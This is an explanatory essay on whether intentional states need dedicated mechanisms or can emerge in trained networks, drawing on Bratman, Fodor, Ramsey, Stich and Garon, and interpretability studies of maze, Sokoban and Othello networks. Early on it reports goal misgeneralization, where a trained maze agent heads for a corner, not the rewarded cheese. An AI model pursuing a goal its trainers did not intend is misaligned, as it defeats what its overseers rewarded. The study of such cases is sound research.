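# Must intentional states have a dedicated mechanism, or can they emerge in a trained system?

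## What the question asks

Beliefs, desires and intentions are intentional states, meaning mental states that are about something, as the belief that a shop is open is about the shop. People ordinarily treat such states as causes of behaviour, as when they say that a woman walked to the shop because she wanted milk and believed the shop was open. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have disagreed since at least the 1970s over what a system must contain for such explanations to be true of it. Some hold that each belief or intention must be a separate internal part or state. Others think it can be a feature of the whole system, which training can produce without anyone building it in. Artificial neural networks intensified the dispute around 1990 and now also supply much of the evidence, since researchers can read and alter a network far more freely than a brain.

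One example is a small network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to reward. Here the reward came when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which always lay near the top-right corner of the maze during training. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes passed it and went to the corner, though nobody had programmed either goal into the network.

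In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated what drove this. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, three simple distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". About halfway through, the network has a stage with 32,768 numbers arranged in 128 grids, and 11 of these grids tracked the position of the cheese. Raising a single number in one of the 11 often sent the mouse to a spot the researchers chose. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any such edit, so other parts of the network must also contribute to cheese-seeking.

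Suppose the mouse intends to reach the cheese. Is the intention in those 11 grids, or does it belong to the network as a whole? The answer depends on several words that people use in different senses, starting with "intentional".

### About something, and on purpose

In philosophy, intentionality is the power of a mental state to be about something or to represent it. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the idea is that a mind is aimed at its object as an arrow is aimed at a target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* points out that hopes, fears and beliefs have this feature as much as intentions do. A fear of spiders is intentional because it is about spiders, not because anyone chooses to have it. An intention is one particular kind of intentional state, with a special role in bringing about action.

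Doing something on purpose also differs from having an intention to do it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) illustrates the difference with an example about video games. A player plays two games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but hitting either one earns a reward. The player hits target 1 through skill, and so hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, the player must equally have intended to hit target 2, and would then have held two intentions while knowing that they could not both succeed. That would be irrational, yet trying for each target was sensible. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without intending that very thing. So even if a brain or network produces purposeful behaviour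 directed at a target, it may not contain an inner state with the content "hit that target".

Belief, desire and intention are propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a content that a sentence can state. To believe that it will rain is to take that to be true, to desire that it rain is to want it to be true, and to intend to water the garden is to be settled on doing so. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the attitude matters as much as the content. An AI system that represents an earthquake as something that has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

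### What an intention does

Many philosophers once treated an intention as a combination of desire and belief. On this view, I intend to raise my arm if I want to signal for a cab and believe that raising it will do so. Bratman rejects this and defines intention by its role in planning. His example, from *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

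Once he has formed the intention, he treats the question whether to go as closed and plans around it. He now has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, which leaves a cab or a bus. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally try to take one then. A cancelled flight would reopen the question whether to go, but by default he does not reconsider it. According to Bratman, creatures like us need such states because deliberation takes time that we may not have when the moment comes, and because we have to coordinate with other people and with our own later selves.

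Unlike intentions, desires can conflict without being irrational. Bratman notes that he can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. It would be a mistake for him to intend both.

His account is influential but has opponents. Elizabeth Anscombe and, more recently, Michael Thompson explain intention through action. On Thompson's view, to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however slight the progress. The opposite approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) calls orthodox, explains intentional action by a mental state of intending. If Thompson is right, looking for an inner state that is the intention starts from a mistake about what intentions are.

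The maze mouse does rather badly by Bratman's standard because its network works out each move afresh from the current picture of the maze. It never decides something at one moment and keeps to that decision at the next. AI researchers usually speak of such a system's "goals", which Chalmers takes to correspond to desires, so a finding about its goals does not by itself show that it has intentions.

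### Looking inside a network

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes training as adjusting the weights little by little, over millions of examples or more, to improve a score on some task. After training, the weights stay the same and only the activations change from input to input.

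This roughly parallels an old distinction among mental states. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. The belief is active, or occurrent, while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. The rest of the time it is a standing belief, which she has even when thinking of something else. Chalmers suggests that a network would hold its standing attitudes in its weights and its active ones in its activations. This fits intentions less well. An intention formed on Tuesday to fly on Sunday is a standing one for most of the week, but it is too short-lived to be a lasting product of training. A network with fixed weights would have to carry it in activations that persist from step to step, or in notes that it writes and later reads.

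A network represents much of its information as patterns across units. The activations at one stage form a list of numbers, *a*. A direction, *d*, is a second list of the same length that specifies a fixed pattern of high and low values. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, *a·d*, which measures how strongly the pattern is present. The same units can be part of many directions.

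Researchers have three main ways of working with such patterns. One is to train a probe, which is a small classifier. They collect activations from inputs whose relevant property they already know, such as sentences with singular or plural subjects. They then train the probe to tell the two kinds apart and test it on new sentences. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

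Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part or direction. The researcher removes it and records what the network then does worse. Removing a direction *d* of length one changes the activation *a* to *a − (a·d)d*. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing the information about singular and plural made a language model worse at matching verbs to subjects. A milder variant swaps activations instead of deleting them. When Mini and colleagues replaced the values in the 11 cheese grids with values from a maze where the cheese lay elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Ablation can mislead if the network has a spare copy of what was removed, because removing the copy it normally uses then does little harm.

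Steering adds a direction *d* to the activations *a*, giving *a + αd*, where *α* sets the strength. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and taking the difference in activations. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, so a direction can evidently influence a behaviour without being able to both increase and decrease it.

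The same experiment shows why Chalmers's point about attitudes matters. Subtracting the vector often had much the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. That makes the 11 grids look more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire to have it. If the mouse has anything like a desire, it may lie in the weights that turn information about the cheese's location into movement toward it.

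### "Dedicated" and "emergent"

People who ask whether intentions need a dedicated mechanism may have any of four things in mind.

A "dedicated mechanism" may mean a part that a builder designed in. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) turned Bratman's account into exact conditions under which an agent may drop a goal, and proposed them as a specification for artificial agents. A programmer who follows it would write commitments into the machine.

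A "dedicated mechanism" may mean a localised part, confined to a few identifiable units or one region. Or it may mean a part reserved for one job, whose units do nothing else. A localised part need not be reserved for one job, since a small region can serve many purposes.

The remaining sense is functional discreteness, and most of the philosophical argument depends on it. A functionally discrete state can be present or absent, active or idle, independently of other states. Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014), in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain*, give the example of an intention to grasp an apple. If the intention is functionally discrete, it has its own identifiable role, the grasping does not happen without it (accidents aside), and it remains the same intention while it interacts with other states. Its physical location doesn't matter, just as a computer file may be stored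 in fragments across a disk and still be deleted without affecting other files. Uithol and colleagues also warn about inferring such states from behaviour, because a grasp can look like a single event with a clear outcome even if the process that produced it contains no equally clear-cut state.

"Emergent" has two senses that are easily confused. In one, a capacity is emergent if a system learned it without anyone designing it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) uses the word this way. It describes an agent that heads for places whose internal representation resembles that of its goal, even when a shorter path leads straight to the goal. This rule came from the learning objective rather than from a programmer.

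In the other sense, something is emergent if the whole has it but no single part does. Millière and Buckner discuss a possible example, a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. The network keeps track of the board, but later work suggests it does so with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right.

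A learned mechanism can still be a discrete part of a network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its designers gave it memory but no planning component. Training produced 59 channels, grids of units laid over the board like those in the maze network, that hold the moves it is going to make. When the researchers stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, so the separation between the two groups is imperfect.

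A designed system can also lack a dedicated mechanism. A toy cart with two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the other side, will turn towards a lamp and drive at it. Its builder planned this behaviour and all the wiring that produces it, but no component represents the lamp or the goal of reaching it.

| | A separable part carries it | No single part carries it |
|---|---|---|
| **A builder designed it** | The temperature setting in a thermostat | The cart's pursuit of the lamp |
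| **Training produced it** | The Sokoban network's plan (Taufeeque and colleagues) | The Othello network's method of tracking the board (Millière and Buckner) |

It is better to ask whether an intentional state must be functionally discrete, and whether it must be an internal state at all, than to ask whether it has a dedicated mechanism or emerges in training.

### Three positions

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for deciding when an artificial agent has a goal. They studied a language model moving across a grid, comparing its moves with the best possible ones and probing its activations for its own position and the goal's position. How much weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on what one thinks an intentional state is.

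The most demanding position requires functionally discrete internal states, a condition philosophers call propositional modularity. On this view, the mouse wants cheese only if the network contains something that could in principle be removed without changing its other states.

A second position is that distributed states are enough. On this view, there must be an internal state with the right content and causal role, but it may be spread over units that also help to carry many other contents. Both positions are versions of representationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind broadly accept representationalism about belief.

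Interpretationism holds that a system has an attitude if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does, whatever its internal structure. The encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone has looked inside his head. Brown and Young (2026) provide a modest real-life parallel in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then put each in mazes with pairs of objects it had never had to choose between. The training didn't require consistent choices, but a single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining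 pairs. An interpretationist can count that as evidence that the agents have preferences without examining their networks.

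## The view that intentional states must be separate internal states

The philosopher Jerry Fodor spent much of his career defending a version of this view. He was impressed by how well people predict one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* quotes his example of a stranger who calls him in New York from Arizona and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later, he arrives at the airport in Arizona and the stranger is there to meet him. The stranger predicted this from a couple of sentences and ordinary assumptions about what people who say such things believe and want. Fodor took the prediction's success as a reason to think that those assumptions are roughly true.

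Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote the conditions Fodor set in *Psychosemantics* (1987) for a science to confirm common sense. The science must recognise states that have causal powers and that can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled, because they have contents. Most of what people take for granted about how beliefs and desires work must also be true of these states. Fodor thought it would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species" if no such science were possible.

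Jones and colleagues argue on Fodor's behalf that beliefs and desires need the support of science, even though comfortable chairs don't, because people cite beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. If science finds no such causes, those explanations are false, even if people go on using the words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor suspected that the everyday concept of belief was too vague for psychology, and insisted only that a mature science would include states that are about things and that cause behaviour.

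### Relations to inner symbols

On Fodor's account, to think that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in a certain relation to an internal representation which means that Marvin is melancholy. As Fodor (1980) explains in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, mental states can therefore differ in the representation, which determines their content, or in the relation, which determines the attitude. Thinking that Sam is melancholy involves a different representation, while hoping or doubting that Marvin is melancholy involves a different relation to the same one. The relation depends on how the system uses the representation, so a person who believes that the plants are watered and a person who intends that they be watered could have the same symbol inside them. The believer would use it to reason about how things are, and the other person would use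 it to plan and act.

Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language, often called Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a mental word for whales and a mental word for mammals combining into a mental sentence that means whales are mammals. On this view, to believe that whales are mammals is to be related in the right way to that sentence.

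Inner sentences are attractive because they can have both a meaning and effects. Suppose someone believes that if John ran, then Mary swam, and then learns that John ran. A simple device in this person could derive the conclusion that Mary swam. Whenever it holds a string of the form "if P then Q" and another string P, it writes down Q. The device responds only to the shapes of the strings, not their meanings, yet if the first two strings are true, the third is true as well. The mathematician Alan Turing had shown how machines could perform such operations, and Fodor thought this explained for the first time how a physical process could also be rational.

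Fodor's view that mental processes respond only to the form of a representation also gave him a reason to hold that different thoughts need different internal states. If the view is right, a difference in meaning can affect mental processes only through a difference in form. Fodor illustrates this with a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that answered questions about imaginary toy blocks and rearranged them on request. Winograd had set the program's memory to what it would have contained if the blocks were real, and the program ran just as it would have with real blocks. Fodor calls it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He concludes that, for a given person and a given attitude, two thoughts can differ in content only if the symbols involved differ in form.

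### The argument from systematic thought

In the 1980s many cognitive scientists turned to connectionism, the project of modelling the mind with neural networks. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought this was a mistake. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they acknowledge that connectionists also believe in mental representations. The two sides disagree about whether those representations have parts.

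They compare two toy machines that can infer A from "A and B". One has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A", and the machine's behaviour depends on that structure. The other machine is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A and B" causes activity in a node labelled "A". The labels are only for readers' convenience. The first node doesn't contain the second, and the network would run the same way under any other labels.

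Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that human thought must work more like the tape machine because it is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think related things. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* summarises Fodor's 1987 version of the argument. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. An inner language would explain this, because both thoughts use the same symbols in a different order. A network with a separate node for each thought might have one node and lack the other. Its designer or its training could supply both, but nothing in that kind of machine guarantees that it will have both.

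A related argument is that people can apparently think indefinitely many different thoughts with a finite brain, which would make sense if they build thoughts out of reusable parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that human abilities are so open-ended, pointing out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such failures come from limited memory and attention. People easily follow the nursery-rhyme sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which also puts clauses inside clauses.

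These arguments are about whether thoughts have parts, and leave open whether each belief is functionally discrete. The network with one node per thought has discrete states, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reject that kind of system. Spreading each thought over many units wouldn't satisfy them either, because they count something as a part of a thought only if it has its own meaning. But they accept that the brain could be a neural network at a lower level of description, provided the network implements a system of symbols, so the fact that brains consist of neurons doesn't count against their view.

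### A robot with built-in intentions

A recent robot design has discrete intentions with very little of the sentence-like structure that Fodor wanted. *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) describes a simulated vehicle with an arm and a camera in a world of tall paint buckets and small cubes that serve as canvases. The robot has a fixed desire for a canvas of a certain colour. It learns from experience which colour a given paint produces on a given canvas, and uses that knowledge to get the colour it wants.

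Each intention in this system has its own node, which represents a small population of neurons. An active node lets a peak of activity form in a linked field, a sheet of simulated neural activity that represents a range of values, such as positions along the floor. The peak's location sets the intention's content, such as where to drive. The node carries the attitude and the field carries the content, rather as in Fodor's scheme.

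Tekülve and Schöner give an equation for the activity of a whole field. For a single node that excites itself, it reduces to

τ · du/dt = −u + h + s + w·σ(u)

Here *u* is the node's activation, *h* is its resting level (a negative number), *s* is the input from elsewhere, and *w* is the strength with which the node excites itself. The constant *τ* sets how fast *u* changes. The function *σ* is close to 0 when *u* is below zero and close to 1 when *u* is above zero. An inactive node settles at *h + s*, so it switches on once *h + s* rises above zero. It then settles at *h + s + w* and switches off only if this sum falls below zero. Starting an intention therefore takes more input than keeping it going, so a passing distraction does not end it. This is a crude version of the stability that Bratman ascribes to intentions.

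A state that sustains itself needs something to stop it, so Tekülve and Schöner pair each intention with a separate detector for its condition of satisfaction, the philosopher John Searle's term for the state of the world that would fulfil it. In one run the robot needs yellow paint. An intention to recall a location makes the robot search its memory of four objects for one that is both yellow and tall, and it finds the yellow bucket. This success releases the intention to drive, which another node has been holding back. The drive intention sends its detector a prediction of where the vehicle should end up. When the vehicle stops there, the signal from its position sensor matches the prediction, and the detector switches the intention off. The detector then loses its input from the intention and switches off as well.

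The intention and its detector must be separate states because they have to be active at different times. The intention must be active before the movement begins, while its condition is still unmet, and the detector must become active only once the condition is met. In this design, perceptions and beliefs don't need a separate detector, since the same activity both represents a blue cube and registers that the representation matches the camera input.

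Another set of nodes signals failure. Later in the run, the robot needed a canvas of a particular colour but had never stored one in memory. A failure node ended the attempt to recall one, and the robot went exploring. It found an object of the right colour, but the object was a bucket, so a second failure signal sent it exploring again. Eventually it found a suitable canvas and painted it.

The robot shows that discrete intentions can control behaviour in a system made of simulated neurons, but it can't show that brains or trained networks work this way, because its designers built in the intention nodes. Even the beliefs it learns about colours go into nodes reserved for beliefs. Tekülve and Schöner call the scenario a toy and describe the robot's goals as "trivial and static".

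### What common sense seems to require

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that everyday talk about beliefs already assumes states as separable as the robot's nodes. They say common sense treats beliefs and other propositional attitudes as functionally discrete states that have content and help to cause behaviour and further attitudes. They call this set of claims propositional modularity. The content matters because people use it to make predictions. For example, someone who sees a dog nearby will typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby, however much such people differ in other respects.

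In their simplest case of discreteness, a man called Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The story makes sense, so people must think of beliefs as things a person can lose one at a time. Henry could not have acquired this belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators, but once he has that background he can gain or lose the belief on its own.

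Alice's case requires more than Henry's. She goes to her office, where she can send some e-mail and thinks she will find her research assistant, and she wants both to send the e-mail and to talk to the assistant. Ramsey and colleagues say that, according to common sense, either desire or both could have caused her to go. Perhaps only the desire to talk to her assistant did so this time, although the desire to send e-mail would have been enough without it. For that to be true, she must have two states at the same time, only one of which causes her to go.

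They tell a similar story about inference. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from what he knows about the hotel, the train, or both, and people assume that there is usually a fact about which of these he used.

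Ramsey and colleagues focus on beliefs but say that the argument extends to all propositional attitudes. Bratman's traveller could likewise give up his plan to meet a friend on Sunday afternoon but keep his plan to fly home that evening.

Most psychological models of memory before connectionism stored facts as separate internal states, as this view requires. In a semantic network (a kind of diagram, not a trained neural network), for instance, each stored fact has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A researcher can delete one fact without changing the rest, and can check whether a particular search of memory activated the node for the fact that cats have paws.

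### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues then built a neural network, Network A, to do a similar job. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units between input and output, and 1 output unit. It has to tell whether each of 16 simple propositions about animals is true. Each proposition is a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it supposedly has. Network B has the same task with one more proposition.

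| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) |

Training continued until Network A's output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions outside its training set, that cats have legs (true) and that cats have scales (false).

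The arithmetic shows why it is hard to find a single belief in such a network. If the inputs are *x₁* to *x₁₆*, hidden unit *j* has the activation

*hⱼ* = *σ*(*bⱼ* + Σ *wᵢⱼxᵢ*)

and the output is

*y* = *σ*(*c* + Σ *vⱼhⱼ*)

where *w* and *v* are the connection weights, *b* and *c* are adjustable constants called biases, and *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, this comes to 68 weights and 5 biases. The biases and the four weights into the output unit contribute to the answer for every proposition. So do the weights from the first input unit, because the codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with a 1. A change to any of these numbers to alter what the network has stored about dogs and fur would in general also affect its answers about fish.

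Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct state or part of Network A represents any particular proposition. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a role when the network answered a question about cats. But people ordinarily assume that the same kind of question about Clouseau has an answer.

A semantic network would represent Network B's extra fact about fish as one additional node. Networks A and B instead differ in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues say that no identifiable difference between them amounts to the added belief.

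Ramsey and colleagues also ask what all the networks that store the information that dogs have fur have in common. Anyone could train more of them by adding or removing a few propositions, and each would have different weights. Common sense treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, a group whose members share something that supports predictions about them. Ramsey and colleagues say that the networks share no such thing when described in terms of weights and units, and form only "a chaotically disjunctive set". A footnote credits Fodor with suggesting this way of putting the problem. The claim goes beyond their evidence, since they compare networks by looking at the weights and report no systematic search for a common feature.

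### If minds are like this, there are no beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if networks of this kind turn out to give the best account of human belief and memory, then eliminativism about the propositional attitudes is right, and there are no beliefs or desires, just as there are no witches. They don't say whether human memory does work this way. They also limit the claim to networks that store information in a widely distributed form, in units that do not individually stand for anything recognisable, and that researchers intend as accounts of thinking itself. A network that merely implements a system of symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the brain might, would give no reason to deny that beliefs exist.

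Even if common sense is wrong about discreteness, it does not follow that beliefs do not exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. Chemists were wrong about phlogiston, the substance they thought burning things gave off, and it did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, because nothing in the networks resembles a belief closely enough to be one. They admit that no general rule distinguishes the two kinds of case and that the verdict is "bound to be a judgment call".

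The philosopher William Lycan, however, expected "belief" to turn out to refer to some information-bearing inner state with only a few of the features that people usually attribute to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues object that by that standard phlogiston would exist too, since chemists could say that it was oxygen all along and that earlier chemists had misdescribed it. They are right to warn against counting just anything as a belief. But phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning object, whereas oxygen combines with it, so the old theory had the central process backwards. When a network stores the information that dogs have fur and gives the right answers because of it, that information does a good part of what people expect a belief to do.

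Fodor accepted that beliefs are states of the kind the argument requires, but he could use it to reject the networks. He could reason that if minds were networks of this kind, people would have no beliefs, and since people plainly have beliefs, minds are not networks of this kind. Ramsey and colleagues expected this response and wrote that Fodor and Pylyshyn might well find their argument congenial. Anyone who accepts the conditional has to deny either that people have beliefs or that minds are networks of this kind, and the conditional does not settle which.

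Some of the objections that Ramsey and colleagues report are really reasons to reject the networks. A person told that the car keys are in the refrigerator can remember this at once, whereas Network A would need extensive retraining to learn a new fact. Other critics doubted that a network that handles fifteen or twenty propositions could ever handle hundreds of thousands. Ramsey and colleagues reply that their thesis survives even if these critics are right, because it is a conditional, and a conditional whose first half is false counts as true. The logic is correct, but the thesis would then imply nothing about human beings.

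### Could the beliefs be there after all?

Other critics tried to find discrete beliefs inside the networks. One suggestion was that a belief is a pattern of activation, since each proposition produces its own pattern. When Network A receives the code for "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last too long for this. A standing belief, such as that kangaroos are marsupials, can last for years, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. A network also has only one overall pattern of activation at a time, but a person has a vast number of beliefs at once.

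This reply works better for standing beliefs than for intentions. An intention to drive to the yellow bucket only has to last until the robot gets there, and the robot holds it as continuing activity. Several of its intentions can also be active together as parts of one pattern. Network A has no such continuing activity, because it computes each answer anew from its input.

Another suggestion was to identify the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. The network is always disposed to respond to "Dogs have fur" with those four values, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is nowhere near water. Dispositions last long enough to be beliefs, but Ramsey and colleagues say that the network's dispositions can't act separately, as beliefs can. Clouseau's belief about the hotel can be at work on one occasion while his belief about the train is idle, and the reverse can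 happen on another. The same weights underlie all of Network A's dispositions, so nothing in it corresponds to one disposition acting without the others.

Another objection is that the network might contain a discrete code that is as hard to spot as the scattered fragments of a computer file. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such a code in their networks, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they say their critics must show that such a code is likely and not merely possible.

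Their Network B comes closer to allowing this than they acknowledge. In the codes for the original 16 propositions, the ninth and tenth digits are always 0. Only "Fish have eggs" has a 1 in those positions, so the eight weights from those two input units to the hidden units don't affect the other answers. Someone could adjust these weights until the network answered "false" to "Fish have eggs" without changing its outputs for the other 16 propositions. Henry likewise lost one belief and kept the rest.

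This exception is limited and results from how the propositions were coded. The eight weights relate to eggs in general, so changing them could also change the network's answer to a question about dogs and eggs. The first 16 propositions have no such weights of their own. The hidden code the critics had in mind would have to let researchers pick out beliefs in general, including those that share all their units with others. The main candidates since then are directions in a network's activations, which can overlap in the same units and still be read or changed separately.

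## The view that distributed states are enough

Two states can share all their units and still be separable, as a small calculation shows. Take four units and two directions, each of length one:

*v₁* = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2

*v₂* = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

Let *v₁* carry the information that the train is out of service and *v₂* the information that the hotel is closed, the two facts in Inspector Clouseau's case. If the first is present with strength 3 and the second with strength 2, the activation is

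*a* = 3*v₁* + 2*v₂* = (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5)

Every unit carries both contents, so no one can tell from the first unit's value of 2.5 alone how much comes from the train and how much from the hotel. But the dot products *a·v₁* = 3 and *a·v₂* = 2 give the exact strengths of the train and hotel contents. Subtracting 3*v₁* from *a* leaves (1, −1, 1, −1). This changes all four units and reduces the train reading to 0, but the hotel reading stays at 2.

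These states are both distributed and functionally discrete. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reasoned that because each weight and bias in their networks held information about many propositions, the networks had no separate states for individual propositions. The example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone.

It works because *v₁* and *v₂* are perpendicular (*v₁·v₂* = 0), but four units have room for only four mutually perpendicular directions. Any further direction must overlap with some of them. For example, *u* = (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 has an overlap of about 0.71 with *v₁*, so removing *v₁* from an activation that consists only of *u* halves the reading along *u*. A stage with thousands of units can hold a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference can be small, but discreteness then becomes a matter of degree.

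### Replies from the 1990s

Connectionists had begun to describe distributed states with their own content before Ramsey and colleagues published their argument. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky discussed a network that represents coffee, and Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, quotes his remark that the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have something like a family resemblance but are not identical. In Fodor's inner language, coffee would have the same symbol each time.

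The philosopher Martin Davies thought that this difference cast doubt on whether networks have beliefs. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that Oscar is unmarried and that Elmer is unmarried. Davies held that, on the ordinary conception of thinking, a single inner state must explain both inferences, namely the person's grasp of the concept "bachelor". If a network has no common state for coffee, then by this standard it has no concept of coffee, and so no beliefs about coffee. But patterns that differ as wholes can still share a direction. For example, 3*v₁* + 2*v₂* and 3*v₁* − 2*v₂* are different patterns, but both have *v₁* at strength 3. Researchers have to measure a network's coffee patterns to find out whether they resemble each other in this way.

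The philosopher Andy Clark looked for beliefs in the way a network's activation patterns group together. In cluster analysis, a researcher runs a network on many inputs, records the hidden units' activations, and groups the most similar patterns, then merges the most similar groups, and so on. Two networks with quite different weights may sort their inputs in the same way, which would answer the complaint that networks storing the same fact have nothing in common.

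Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, imagines a creature whose behavior is as complex as ours and whose activation space has a region devoted to representing that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. Clark can't see in what sense such a creature lacks an inner item corresponding to the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports some experimental evidence that different networks can share such a feature. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell devised a way to compare activation patterns across networks with different structures and found that networks trained on the same task developed strongly similar patterns.

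The entry also describes Francisco Calvo Garzón's objection that if two people know very different things about their grandmothers, the patterns for "grandmother" in their brains should be far apart, although both have the concept. This is a problem for any theory that defines a concept by its relations to everything else a person knows, whether or not the theory involves networks. Clark thought it unrealistic to expect a region in a single network to encode anything as familiar as a mouse eating seeds. Brain damage can produce isolated and curious deficits, which suggested to him that many small specialist networks contribute to each everyday ability. He concluded that a belief may be a fact about the whole organism, which goes further than saying that it is spread over many units.

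Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, argued against Ramsey and colleagues' assumption that if the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. Forster and Saidel built a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

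Ramsey replied that no part of the model was both truly distributed and causally discrete. He was more open to the idea that networks that store the same fact have something in common. His criticism may be right about that model, but it can't hold in general, because *v₁* and *v₂* each involve all four units and either can be removed without the other.

Someone on Ramsey's side could object that *v₁* and *v₂* are really localised states, because if the axes of the graph ran along them, each content would have its own axis. However, the units are not an arbitrary choice of axes. Each one applies its fixed function to its own value, so it makes sense to ask whether a content is confined to a few units. And if the objection were right, it would help anyone hoping to find discrete beliefs in networks.

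### Which belief did the work?

Clark also proposed a way to say which belief caused an action without finding separate states. Stich explains it with an example in *Do True Believers Exist?* A man sees a car crash and dials 999. His belief that there had been a crash was a cause because he wouldn't have dialled without it, but his belief that cats have fur wasn't, because he would have dialled anyway.

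Stich objects that the test fails when a person has a second reason for the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau infers from his belief about the train that the butler is lying, and doesn't use his belief about the hotel. Without the train belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the train belief wasn't a cause. Stich points out that people often have several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion.

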